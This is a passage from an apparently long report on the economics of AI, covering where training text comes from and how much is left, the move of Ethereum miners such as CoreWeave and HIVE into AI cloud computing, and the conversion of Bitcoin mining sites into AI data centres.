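When OpenAI was preparing to train GPT-2, which it released in 2019, it found Common Crawl too full of unintelligible pages. Paying people to sort through the web would have been very expensive, so it used choices that users of the discussion site Reddit had already made for free. They post links to pages they find interesting and vote on one another's posts. OpenAI collected every outside page linked from a Reddit post with a score of at least three. After cleaning and removing duplicates, the 45 million links yielded about eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which OpenAI called WebText.

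GPT-3 (2020) needed far more than that, so OpenAI returned to Common Crawl. It trained a simple classifier to tell pages like those in WebText, Wikipedia and books from ordinary crawled pages, and kept mainly the pages that scored well. Along with the removal of near-duplicates, this cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Reddit's voters had, in effect, chosen one part of the training data directly and helped choose the largest part indirectly. The model trained on 300 billion tokens in these proportions:

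| Source | Tokens available | Share of training | Average uses of each token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| First collection of books | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Second collection of books | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

(The shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.) OpenAI used the text it considered best several times over, but used less than half of its filtered Common Crawl pages. Authors and publishers had produced the books to sell, unlike the rest of the text.

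This free text would have been expensive to commission. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year. At that rate, about 30,000 people would have needed a year to write GPT-3's training text, working every day and typing without pause. If each earned $30,000, their wages would have totaled about $900 million. Outside estimates put the computing cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million.

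### Plentiful data and clever models

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google, had argued for relying on this kind of data a decade earlier. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), they wrote that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" trained on less. They compared the Brown Corpus, a carefully annotated collection of a million English words, with a trillion-word collection that Google had taken from unfiltered web pages in 2006. Google's collection was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences and had no annotations, but they thought its size, a million times that of the Brown Corpus, more than made up for this.

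"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also offered an explanation for why machine translation and speech recognition had advanced faster than seemingly easier tasks such as sorting documents by topic. People translate and transcribe every day because somebody needs the result. The European Union publishes its laws in many languages, and broadcasters caption their programmes, so examples of the whole task already exist. People don't routinely diagram sentences, so researchers who want examples have to pay experts, who work slowly and often disagree. Writing out knowledge by hand for computers was even more expensive. One project that encoded a chemistry textbook spent $10,000 a page.

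Their best example of a threshold came from image editing. Two researchers wrote a program that removed an unwanted object from a photograph and filled the hole with a piece of another photograph. It worked badly when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but quite well when it had millions.

Halevy and colleagues were right about the data, and their advice to learn from unlabelled text anticipated how GPT-3 would learn, but they were less right about the models. They favoured enormous tables of how often short sequences of words occur, and warned that abstract representations with no counterpart in language are hard to learn. GPT-3 consists of such representations. A table of five-word sequences cannot keep track of who is speaking from one page of a novel to the next, however many novels go into it. The web's text became much more valuable once researchers had more elaborate models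 to train on it and the chips to train them.

### Services that gathered data on purpose

Some consumer services existed partly or mainly to collect data. In 2007 Google opened GOOG-411, a free telephone line that connected American callers to any business they named. Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice-president, said that year that she doubted it would make money, and that Google had built it to collect the speech it needed to train a recognition system. Google closed the line in 2010. Because Google paid for the calls to get training data, GOOG-411 is a clear exception to the by-product account.

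It also counts slightly against Halevy and colleagues' claim that speech transcription is one of the tasks with plenty of ready-made examples. Captioned television mostly contains trained speakers in quiet studios. Google wanted recordings of ordinary people saying the names of local businesses into bad telephones, and the web had very few of them.

reCAPTCHA is harder to classify. Luis von Ahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University launched it in 2007 as a test to keep automated programs from signing up to websites. It showed the visitor two distorted words, one that the system already knew and one from a scanned book or newspaper that text-recognition software had failed to read. A visitor who got the known word right was probably human, and probably right about the other one too. In its first year people deciphered about 440 million words this way. Google bought the company in 2009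 and later used the same kind of test to have people read house numbers and identify objects in photographs. The websites wanted protection from spam, which makes them an adjacent industry in the ordinary sense, but the choice of what to show visitors came from whoever needed the data.

Von Ahn had earlier made the ESP game, in which two strangers saw the same image and scored points when they typed the same word. Players labelled millions of images for fun. Deng and colleagues found that the labels were of limited use, because players in a hurry typed general words such as "bird" rather than specific ones such as "sparrow", and because only 60,000 of the images were public.

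All three services collected specific data that people did not already post in the right form. They were small compared with the web, and a company that wanted general knowledge had no reason to build such a service. The by-product account fits most of the text and images that AI has used, but it fits labels and specialised recordings poorly.

### How much human text is left

Villalobos and colleagues base their estimate of available text on Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. Multiplying this by the average amount of text on a page and dividing by about four bytes per token gives over 400 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raises the central estimate to 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They estimate that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens.

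Only 10 to 40 percent of web text seems good enough to train on after duplicates are removed. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which is probably equivalent to having at most three to five times as much text. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition triples its value, the effective supply is about 300 trillion tokens, which is also the estimate in a summary by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024).

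The largest training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would grow from 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Meta's Llama 3 models in 2024, to 300 trillion in about three and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. The trend held for at least the first year. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen3 models, trained on 36 trillion tokens. But some of that text came from scanned documents and from Alibaba's older models, as one might expect if good web pages were getting harder to find.

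The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, and describes models as already close to that limit. Llama 3 was trained on more than that two years earlier, so the estimate must use a stricter standard of quality than developers do. The report estimates that video could supply up to 10,000 trillion tokens, although it notes that a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph. But Villalobos and colleagues estimate that existing images and video are equivalent to about 1,650 trillion text tokens, and do not think that would prevent a shortage.

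For a slowdown, the growth of the stock matters more than its size. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, because old pages disappear roughly as fast as new ones arrive. The number of internet users grows by only 2 to 4 percent a year, and people do not seem to write more each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the stock grows by between zero and 10 percent a year. A two-year slowdown would then add at most about a fifth to it, which is less than price-performance gains in a single year. An archive such as Common Crawl grows slightly faster, because it keeps copies of pages that have vanished.

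### Crawling restrictions and licences

Website owners can also refuse to let their sites be copied, usually through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. The file works only if the crawler's operator obeys it. It dates from the 1990s, when owners mostly worried about crawlers overloading their servers.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) checked 14,000 of the sites behind three large public training sets, using archived copies of their robots.txt files. Sites that fully blocked at least one AI developer's or web archive's crawler accounted for about 1 percent of the text in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and for news sites it reached nearly 45 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling for about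 45 percent of the text in one of the three sets, though most crawlers ignore these terms.

A page counts as restricted in these figures if its owner blocks any one of several crawlers, so the figures can overstate how much text is closed to each developer. In the main sample of large sites, owners blocked OpenAI from 26 percent of the text, Anthropic and Common Crawl from 13 percent each, and Meta from 4 percent.

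Websites continued to block AI crawlers after 2024, but most remained open to them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that, among the million most popular websites in August and September 2025, 10.6 percent fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl's and 9.1 percent blocked Anthropic's. About 4 percent blocked even Google's search crawler. These figures count every website equally, regardless of size, so they cannot be compared directly with Longpre's, which are shares of text.

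By November 2026, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cited research showing that websites' blocking of AI crawlers surged early and then grew more slowly, while a small but growing number of sites invited the crawlers in. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, now lets site owners state separately whether a page may be used for search, for answering an AI user's question or for training.

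The sites that block AI crawlers are often the ones developers most want. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites keep their lists of blocked crawlers up to date, while misinformation sites mostly don't update theirs. A developer that obeys these blocks will therefore get a gradually worse sample of new writing.

Restrictions have much less effect on text that developers already have. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a set of images and captions drawn from Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, and still found 353,000 sites whose robots.txt files mention Common Crawl's crawler. It attributes this to many owners adding the rule after the crawler had visited. A slowdown would not remove the copies already collected.

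Some owners prefer to sell access to their content. In early 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its posts, and News Corp's deal with OpenAI that May was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. AI companies are also buying up used books. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report from July 2026, describes single orders of 1,000 to a million copies and booksellers whose sales rose fivefold within months.

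Licensing makes websites suppliers to AI companies, but so far those companies are minor customers for sites with large audiences. In 2024, Reddit earned 91 percent of its $1.3 billion revenue from advertising and most of the rest from data licences. If an investment slump had ended every licence, Reddit would have lost less than a tenth of its revenue and would probably have gone on storing posts much as before.

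Advertising itself is a bigger worry, because a search engine that answers a question at the top of the page gives people less reason to visit the site the answer came from. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15 percent when none did. A plateau or a pause would leave these summaries in place, and sites that depend on advertising would keep losing visitors.

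### What people post now

A growing share of new web pages contains text that AI wrote or edited. Visokay and colleagues ran AI-text detectors over 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and, after correcting for the detectors' mistakes, estimated the share at 24 percent in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

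*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at Pew (2026), found AI text on only 10 percent of English pages a month earlier. Visokay and colleagues found AI text more common in English, at 33 percent. Both teams used the same detector, but the Pew team reported the pages it flagged without correcting for those it missed, which probably explains part of the gap. The Pew team also counted only pages that AI had written or substantially edited.

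Both totals include old pages that no AI could have written. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found such signs in roughly 35 percent of English websites newly published by mid-2025. The marketing agency Graphite found that the AI-written share of news articles, blog posts and listicles had stayed near 50 percent for over a year, as reported in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

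AI text has spread least on the sites where developers would look first for good writing. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by how many important sites link to them. AI wrote or helped write 11.6 percent of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, compared with 27.5 percent among the small businesses and personal sites at the bottom. The share on US university and government domains was about 6 percent.

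The AI share of pages can rise without people writing any less. Stack Overflow, where programmers ask one another for help, provides more direct evidence of whether people are writing less. *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that users once posted over 200,000 questions a month there, and that the number was below 50,000 two years after ChatGPT appeared. The site peaked in 2014 and was already well past that peak when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so ChatGPT explains only part of the fall. The article also describes a study of 24,304 active contributors over the 17 months after ChatGPT's release, in which the most skilled and best-regarded users were the most likely to leave. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9 to 25.7 percent.

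Programmers now describe their problems to a chatbot instead of asking in public, and the company that runs it may keep a record of the conversation, including whether the suggested fix worked. During a plateau or a pause, these private records would keep growing while the public ones shrank, but only AI companies with many users would have them. If a slump made chatbots scarce or expensive, some people might go back to asking in public, though it is unclear how many would return to a forum whose experts have left.

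Governments could pay for data too. Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, and *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. As with GOOG-411, this data would be made on purpose, but a state might keep paying for it after private investors lost interest.

### Whether AI-written text spoils training

The argument that training on model-written text makes models worse is that rare facts disappear. Suppose a fact appears on one web page in a million, and a model that has learned the web perfectly writes a million new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a second model trained only on those pages could not learn the fact, and neither could any later model trained only on its predecessor's output. Each generation loses more of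 the unusual material and repeats its predecessor's mistakes. Researchers call this model collapse, and Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which it happened.

Content on the real web shows some sign of narrowing. Dolezal and colleagues measured how close pairs of pages were in meaning, and AI-written pages scored 33 percent higher than the others. They found no statistically significant decline in factual accuracy as AI text spread.

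The chain in the collapse argument is unrealistic, however, because developers can keep using the old text. Common Crawl's archives from before 2022 contain almost no AI text and will stay that way. Villalobos and colleagues also cite work in which mixing human writing with a model's output reduced the problem. People also choose what to publish, and a model can learn something new from an AI-written page that somebody has corrected or added their own facts to. Dolezal and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether the damage occurs when the text comes from many different models, as it does on the web.

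Developers deliberately train on AI-written text when they can check it. A program can run code or verify a mathematical answer, and discard whatever fails. Villalobos and colleagues consider this one of the most promising ways around a data shortage, but note that it is less clear how to check ordinary prose.

AI text on the web seems to dilute training data more than it damages it. It makes good pages harder to find and adds little that a developer could not generate for itself. During a slowdown, the amount of useful text would therefore probably grow more slowly than the number of pages.

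### Practice tasks

A shortage of new web text would also matter less than it once did, because developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clear demonstration, in which it took a model already trained on text and trained it further on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model's success rate on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, rose from 16 percent to 71 percent without any new web text.

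Developers rarely publish enough to divide up their gains this way. xAI said in July 2025 that it had used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on the earlier training. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of the improvement in mathematics and programming since 2024. It does less for knowledge of obscure facts or of languages with few speakers, which a model still has to learn from text. It also can only strengthen approaches that the model already sometimes uses. DeepSeek's model could attempt the contest problems because it had first been trained on trillions of tokens of text. The existing stock of web pages therefore remains essential, even if additions to it matter less.

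AI companies pay for most practice tasks themselves. They hire specialist firms to build imitation shopping sites, offices and software projects in which a model can work and a program can grade the result. According to press reports in 2025, Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion on these within a year. The specialist firms have few customers besides AI companies, so their position is roughly that of the Lisp machine makers. A slump would take away their business, and a pause might too, since models use the tasks mainly in training.

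Software is a partial exception, because programmers produce raw material for practice tasks as they work. When somebody fixes a bug in a public project, the record often includes a description of the problem, the faulty code, and a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. An AI developer can turn that into a practice task with little effort. Programmers would keep leaving these records through any of the three slowdowns, because they want their software to work.

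## Ethereum miners who became AI cloud companies

In 2012 most of the gaming cards that could have trained neural networks were in people's homes, one or two to a computer. Cryptocurrency miners later bought the same kind of card by the thousand, and the larger miners put them in warehouses with enough power to run them day and night. When Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended mining in September 2022, miners lost most of the income from these cards within hours. ChatGPT was released eleven weeks later. One former miner, CoreWeave, became a very large AI company, but it used hardly any of its old mining cards to do so, even though the timing seemed ideal for reusing them.

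### Why Ethereum ran on gaming cards

A cryptocurrency keeps its record of payments on many computers, and mining decides who adds the next batch of payments, called a block. A miner attaches an arbitrary number to the block and runs both through a hash function, a calculation whose result looks random but is easy for others to check. If the result falls below a target, the miner adds the block and collects newly created coins; otherwise, the miner tries another number. Nobody knows a better method than guessing, so income depends on guesses per second and the price of electricity. The Ethereum network adjusted the difficulty to keep blocks about 13 seconds apart, so each graphics card earned less as more joined (McDonald, 2021, *Ethereum Emissions*).

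Bitcoin's hash function is a fixed sequence of additions, rotations and logical operations. A GPU must fetch and decode an instruction for each one, while an ASIC, a chip built for one task, has the whole sequence wired in. ProgPoW, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal for a new mining method, puts the possible gain from an ASIC at about 1,000 times. Bitcoin ASICs went on sale in 2013, and mining bitcoin on a GPU soon cost more in electricity than it earned.

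Ethereum's designers wanted people to be able to mine with hardware they could buy in a shop, so they made memory the bottleneck. They reasoned, according to *Mining algorithms* on Ethereum's website, that the computer industry had already spent billions of dollars improving memory and an ASIC designer would struggle to do much better. Each guess needed 64 reads of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in a large table, or 8,192 bytes in total. Nvidia's RTX 3080 gaming card can read 760 gigabytes a second, which allows about 93 million guesses a second, close to what miners got. Gaming cards have such fast memory because they constantly fetch textures. The ProgPoW proposal estimates that an ASIC could be only about twice as efficient as a GPU at this job.

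The table also grew, from one gigabyte in 2015 to about five in 2022. At the end of 2020 it became too large for cards with four gigabytes of memory, so nearly all the cards still mining in 2022 had more than that.

### The two booms

The price of ether, Ethereum's currency, rose from about $10 to over $1,400 in the year to January 2018. Miners bought more than three million graphics cards for $776 million in 2017 and drove up card prices sharply, according to *JPR on Q4 2017 Add-In Board Market* (Computer Graphics World, 2018). *Crypto-currency impact on Add-in Boards* (Dow, 2017), an earlier report from JPR, counted 4.6 million cards bought by miners since early 2015.

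Nvidia launched a card for miners in May 2017 and reported the card's sales separately from gaming. But miners kept buying GeForce gaming cards, which they could later sell to gamers, and Nvidia counted those as gaming sales. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) found that Nvidia had information showing that mining drove much of its gaming growth in two quarters of fiscal 2018, and had not told investors. Nvidia paid $5.5 million to settle the case in May 2022, without admitting or denying the findings.

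The amount is still disputed. Experts hired by shareholders who sued Nvidia estimated that it had understated its mining revenue by about $1.13 billion, according to Kessler Topaz's *Ninth Circuit Revives “Crypto Mining” Securities Fraud Suit Against NVIDIA*. Gupta Wessler (2024) cites a Royal Bank of Canada estimate of at least $1.35 billion. Both law firms represent the shareholders, but even their figures are only about an eighth to a seventh of Nvidia's roughly $9 billion in gaming revenue over those quarters. The News International's *Nvidia agrees to pay $290 million to settle 2018 crypto investor lawsuit* (2026) reports that Nvidia denied wrongdoing when it agreed to settle, that insurers will cover most of the settlement, and that a judge still has to approve it.

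Mining revenue was also much less dependable than gaming revenue. *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. Nvidia Corp* (Fletcher and Sanchez, 2023), an appeals court ruling in the same lawsuit, recounts how Nvidia's share price fell 28.5 percent in two trading days in November 2018, after Jensen Huang blamed unsold cards on a "crypto hangover". When mining becomes unprofitable, miners stop buying cards and sell their used ones, which then compete with new ones. A chipmaker could therefore hardly plan a new generation of products around miners.

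The second boom, from late 2020 to mid-2022, was much bigger. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* reports an estimate by Bitpro Consulting that miners spent $15 billion over 18 months and took about 10 percent of the supply of separate graphics chips. Digital Trends reports a higher share for miners, a quarter of all GPU sales in the first half of 2021.

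The average card cost $1,056 in 2021, about three times the 2019 price, according to TechRadar. At that price, $15 billion would buy about 14 million cards. TechRadar puts total sales for 2021 at $51.8 billion, which implies about 49 million cards. If cards sold at that rate throughout the 18 months, miners may have bought close to a fifth of them. The 10 percent estimate is perhaps lower because it includes laptop chips.

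Graphics card prices followed mining income, though the pandemic also raised them by increasing demand for gaming and disrupting chip production. When China banned mining in 2021, average income for a given amount of mining fell 47 percent from May to June. Harper reports in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* that the price of the RTX 3080 fell 11 percent in June and another 16 percent in July. Much of the extra money went to resellers, not Nvidia. At the peak, resellers were getting more than twice the RTX 3080's list price of $699.

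### What happened to the cards

Ethereum's developers had planned from early on to replace mining with proof of stake, in which people who deposit some of the currency take turns adding blocks. They made the change, known as the Merge, on 15 September 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022) found that an RTX 3090's potential earnings on one mining service fell from about $2.80 a day to about $0.65, less than the $0.96 of electricity its computer used.

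The article also estimates how many cards were affected from the combined speed of Ethereum's miners, about 900 trillion guesses a second. Reaching that speed would take 9.5 million RTX 3080s, but many of the real cards were older and slower, so there were probably closer to 20 million.

McDonald's figures lead to a similar estimate. He estimates that the network's power use peaked at 3.3 gigawatts in May 2022, and that a typical card used 109 watts, or about 145 watts including its share of cooling and losses. That makes 23 million cards at the peak. By September the network was nearly a fifth slower, which suggests about 18 million cards. This is only a partial check, because McDonald also starts from the network's speed. Hashnode gives a range of 27 to 53 million, but 53 million cards would have averaged about half the speed of an RX 580, a mid-range card from 2017.

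The number of GPUs could be lower because ASICs also mined Ethereum. The ProgPoW proposal says ASICs may have done as much as 40 percent of the mining, which would leave about 12 million GPUs. However, the proposal argues for a change that would shut ASICs out, and McDonald found that GPUs did most of the mining.

Few of these cards were much use for AI. In November 2021, 55 percent of the GPUs reporting to HiveOS, a popular program for managing mining computers, were Nvidia's and the rest were AMD's. Most AI software was written for CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia chips, so the AMD cards, nearly half the total, were hard to use for AI.

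Memory was a bigger problem. The eight-gigabyte RX 580 made up a third of the AMD cards, and the RTX 3070, which also has eight gigabytes, made up 17 percent of the Nvidia cards. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, so just holding the model would take 44 such cards, and training it needs several times as much memory. Smaller models such as Stable Diffusion, an image generator released three weeks before the Merge, could run on a single good gaming card.

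GPUs can pool their memory if they can exchange data quickly, but mining computers were built as cheaply as possible. A miner's GPUs send almost nothing to one another, so builders typically connected each one to the main board through a single data lane, which carries at most about one gigabyte a second. McDonald found that most mining came from computers with around six GPUs, and that the rest of the computer could use as little as 20 watts.

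Suppose those six cards train one model with 300 million parameters, about the most that fits comfortably in eight gigabytes of memory. After each batch of examples, every card has to send about 0.6 gigabytes of proposed changes to the parameters. That takes at least 0.6 seconds over one lane, so the cards could easily spend more time waiting than calculating. The same transfer would take a few thousandths of a second in Nvidia's AI servers of the time, which connected eight A100 chips at 600 gigabytes a second each. A miner could move the cards to better boards, but those cost thousands of dollars, and connections between computers would still be slow.

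Miners also faced a legal obstacle. In January 2018 Nvidia changed its software licence to forbid the use of GeForce cards in data centres, except for cryptocurrency. A mining warehouse that switched its GeForce cards to AI would therefore lose Nvidia's permission to use them.

The RTX 3090, with 24 gigabytes of memory, was the best of the common mining cards for AI. If one in twenty of the Nvidia cards was a 3090, there were about 550,000 of them. In theory, they could do as much arithmetic as roughly 40,000 H100s, more than twice as many as Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. The one-in-twenty share is a guess, but it makes little difference because hardly any of these cards had the connections to work together on a large model. Perhaps a few million of the 20 million cards were worth having for small, separate jobs, and almost none for training large language models.

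Some miners switched to other currencies. In *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) tracked the guessing speed of the networks that gained miners. At the peak, at least 41 percent of Ethereum's mining power had moved to those networks. Five months later only about 12 percent was still there, and it earned roughly an eighth of what Ethereum had paid. Some of these miners were speculating on a price rise, and others used the cards to heat their homes.

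Nobody counted the rest, but Harper expected miners to sell or scrap most of it and noted that many had sold over the summer. He thought industrial miners might put some to other uses. The Block pointed out before the Merge that most of Ethereum's miners were individuals or small operators. They could list a card on eBay in minutes, while starting an AI business would have required customers, fast internet connections and staff. Some rented out their cards through online marketplaces, but most of the cards probably ended up in gaming computers.

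### CoreWeave

Three commodity traders founded CoreWeave in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, to mine ether. They renamed it in 2019, after the first crash, and began renting GPUs to film studios and others who needed computing power. When a GPU had no customer, the company could use it to mine ether. Owning more GPUs than customers want is normally a major risk for a new cloud company, and mining reduced that risk.

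CoreWeave was buying data-centre chips well before the Merge. From 2021 it supplied computing power to EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that wanted to build a public alternative to GPT-3. The group trained its 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on 96 A100s in servers with fast links between them, and released it in February 2022. That equipment would have been a poor purchase for mining, because most of its cost was for memory capacity and connections that mining does not need.

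The company published its accounts in March 2025, when it filed to sell shares to the public.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $15.8 million | $228.9 million | $1.92 billion |
| Net loss | $31 million | $594 million | $863 million |
| Data centres at year end | 3 | 10 | 32 |

CoreWeave was running more than 250,000 GPUs by the end of 2024, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused cloud computing provider CoreWeave files for an estimated $3.5 billion IPO* (2025). Microsoft provided 62 percent of its revenue that year. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025) gives the revenue figures from the IPO filing, and The Block gives the losses for 2023 and 2024.

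CoreWeave has kept growing since. In November 2025 it told investors to expect about $5.1 billion in revenue for the year. It planned to spend $12 billion to $14 billion on equipment and sites in 2025, and well over twice as much in 2026.

The mining cards contributed almost nothing to CoreWeave's financing. Even 100,000 used cards at $500 each would have been worth only $50 million, while the company had raised $12.9 billion in debt by the end of 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Lenders secured those loans on the new chips and on customers' contracts to rent them. Used gaming cards would have made poor collateral because their prices had just fallen by 60 percent in a year.

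Power contracts mostly did not carry over either. At McDonald's figure of 145 watts per card, 100,000 mining cards need about 15 megawatts. CoreWeave was using around 360 megawatts at the end of 2024. Much of that was at sites it had leased since the Merge, some of it under a 12-year, $10.2 billion contract with Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that CoreWeave later tried to buy.

CoreWeave's relationships with investors and suppliers are harder to judge. The hedge fund Magnetar invested $50 million in the company in 2021, when it still mined, and in 2023 helped lead its first big loan secured by H100s, for $2.3 billion. CoreWeave had also been buying from Nvidia for years, and was among the first companies to offer H100s. Nvidia invested in CoreWeave in 2023 and also rents computing power from it. But Nvidia had its own reasons to help CoreWeave, which, unlike Amazon, Google and Microsoft,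 was not developing chips to compete with Nvidia's. It might well have helped a cloud company that had never mined.

Operating skill probably mattered most. By 2022 CoreWeave's staff had spent years buying, installing and repairing GPUs in large numbers, and had already run a cluster for training a language model. That gave them a lead of a year or two when customers would sign with almost anyone who had H100s. Mining experience was not essential, though, since Lambda and Nebius built similar but smaller businesses without it.

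### HIVE

HIVE, a Canadian company that also began mining ether in 2017, made a more direct attempt to reuse its cards. It had about 38,000 Nvidia GPUs, many of them professional models with more memory than gaming cards and no restriction on data-centre use. It put some of them in proper servers and rented them out for AI and other computing work. In the year to March 2025, this brought in about $10 million, compared with $105 million from mining, by then of Bitcoin.

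That is about $270 for each of the 38,000 cards, while CoreWeave's 2024 revenue was about $7,700 for each GPU it had at the end of 2024. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because HIVE never rented out its whole fleet and an H100 costs roughly ten times as much as one of HIVE's cards. But CoreWeave's customers wanted thousands of fast chips connected together, which HIVE could not offer with its equipment.

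Hut 8, another Canadian miner, was in a worse position. It spent $30 million on GPUs in 2021, according to McDonald, but these were Nvidia's mining-only cards, which had no display outputs, so Hut 8 could not sell them to gamers.

Kiffer and colleagues note that both HIVE and Hut 8 reported major losses after turning to AI. Those losses are weak evidence that the AI work failed, because both companies still depended on bitcoin, whose price fell by more than 60 percent in 2022. CoreWeave lost far more than either, but it was spending on growth and had customers under contract. In late 2024 HIVE began ordering H100s and H200s of its own.

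## Bitcoin mining sites let to AI companies

The specialized chips (ASICs) that mine Bitcoin cannot be used for AI, so a miner who wants AI companies as customers has to remove them. AI companies can use the site's land, grid connection, and substation, which lowers the transmission line's voltage to a level that buildings can use. By late 2026, the owners of such sites had signed AI contracts worth well over $100 billion.

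Electricity is a miner's main running cost, so miners looked for plenty of cheap power, even in remote places. Sometimes an older industry had already built the grid connection. Riot Platforms, one of the largest American miners, has a mine at Rockdale, Texas, next to a former Alcoa aluminium smelter, and TeraWulf put one of its first mines beside a closed coal power station in New York State. Elsewhere miners paid for new lines and substations, as Riot did at Corsicana, south of Dallas.

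### From mining sheds to data centres

A typical mine is a group of long metal sheds where fans pull outside air across machines that each draw about 3.5 kilowatts. The machines send and receive so little data that a household internet connection could almost handle it. If the power fails for an hour, the miner loses only that hour's income. Miners in Texas also earn money by switching off when the grid is short of power. Riot Platforms (2026) reports $10.1 million in credits from this in the second quarter of 2026.

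AI companies need much more from a building than bitcoin miners do, and cooling is usually the biggest change. One of Nvidia's racks of 72 linked GPUs draws around 120 kilowatts, about as much as 34 mining machines, in a cabinet the size of a large fridge. Air cannot carry that much heat out of so small a space. Builders therefore install systems that pump liquid through metal plates on the chips, with pipes, heat exchangers and outdoor coolers to get rid of the heat.

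A mine converted for AI needs backup power, because a training run that loses power has to restart from the last saved copy of the model, and a chatbot's users notice an outage at once. Builders install batteries for the first few minutes and generators for anything longer. Riot is building its largest data centre at Rockdale to a standard called Tier 3, which lets staff take any one piece of power or cooling equipment out of service without shutting down the computers. If the mine got its connection by promising to switch off on request, the owner may also need a new agreement with the utility.

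The site then needs high-capacity fibre-optic cables, preferably along two separate routes so that a single cut cannot disconnect it. Few mining sheds can take all this equipment, so owners usually build new halls beside the sheds or in their place. IREN, an Australian company that started out mining bitcoin, has instead been replacing ASICs with air-cooled GPUs in its existing buildings in British Columbia. Riot also converted part of Rockdale for the chipmaker AMD, at a cost of $89.8 million for 25 megawatts, according to Particle.news' *Riot Platforms Lands AMD AI Data-Center Lease After Buying Rockdale Site*.

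| What the money buys | Cost per megawatt |
| --- | --- |
| Mining sheds and their electrical equipment, without machines | usually under $1 million |
| Two new building shells that Riot planned at Corsicana in 2025 | $1.9 million |
| Riot's conversion at Rockdale for AMD | $3.6 million |
| A complete new AI data centre, without chips | roughly $10 million or more |
| The chips and other computing equipment inside it | roughly $30 million |

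The figure for the shells comes from *Riot Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* and covers little besides the structure. Riot told investors it also had to buy another 67 acres next to its Corsicana site, design a campus and recruit a data-centre team. The figure for chips is based on IREN's agreement to buy $5.8 billion of GPUs and related equipment from Dell for 200 megawatts of data centres.

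A mine's existing equipment therefore saves an AI company only a few hundred thousand dollars per megawatt on a project that costs $40 million per megawatt, which is too little to determine its choice of site. But it can save a lot of time, because a large new grid connection takes three to seven years in much of the United States. In August 2026 Riot announced a 191-megawatt lease at Rockdale. It expects to deliver the first half in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. Its chief executive, Jason Les, emphasises that Riot's power is "already fully approved and energized".

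A developer without a grid connection could build while waiting for one, so using a mining site saves only the part of the wait that would remain after construction. If the wait were five years and construction took two, the saving would be three years. At recent rents, a landlord would earn about $6 million per megawatt in that time, several times what the mine cost to build.

### Mining income and rent

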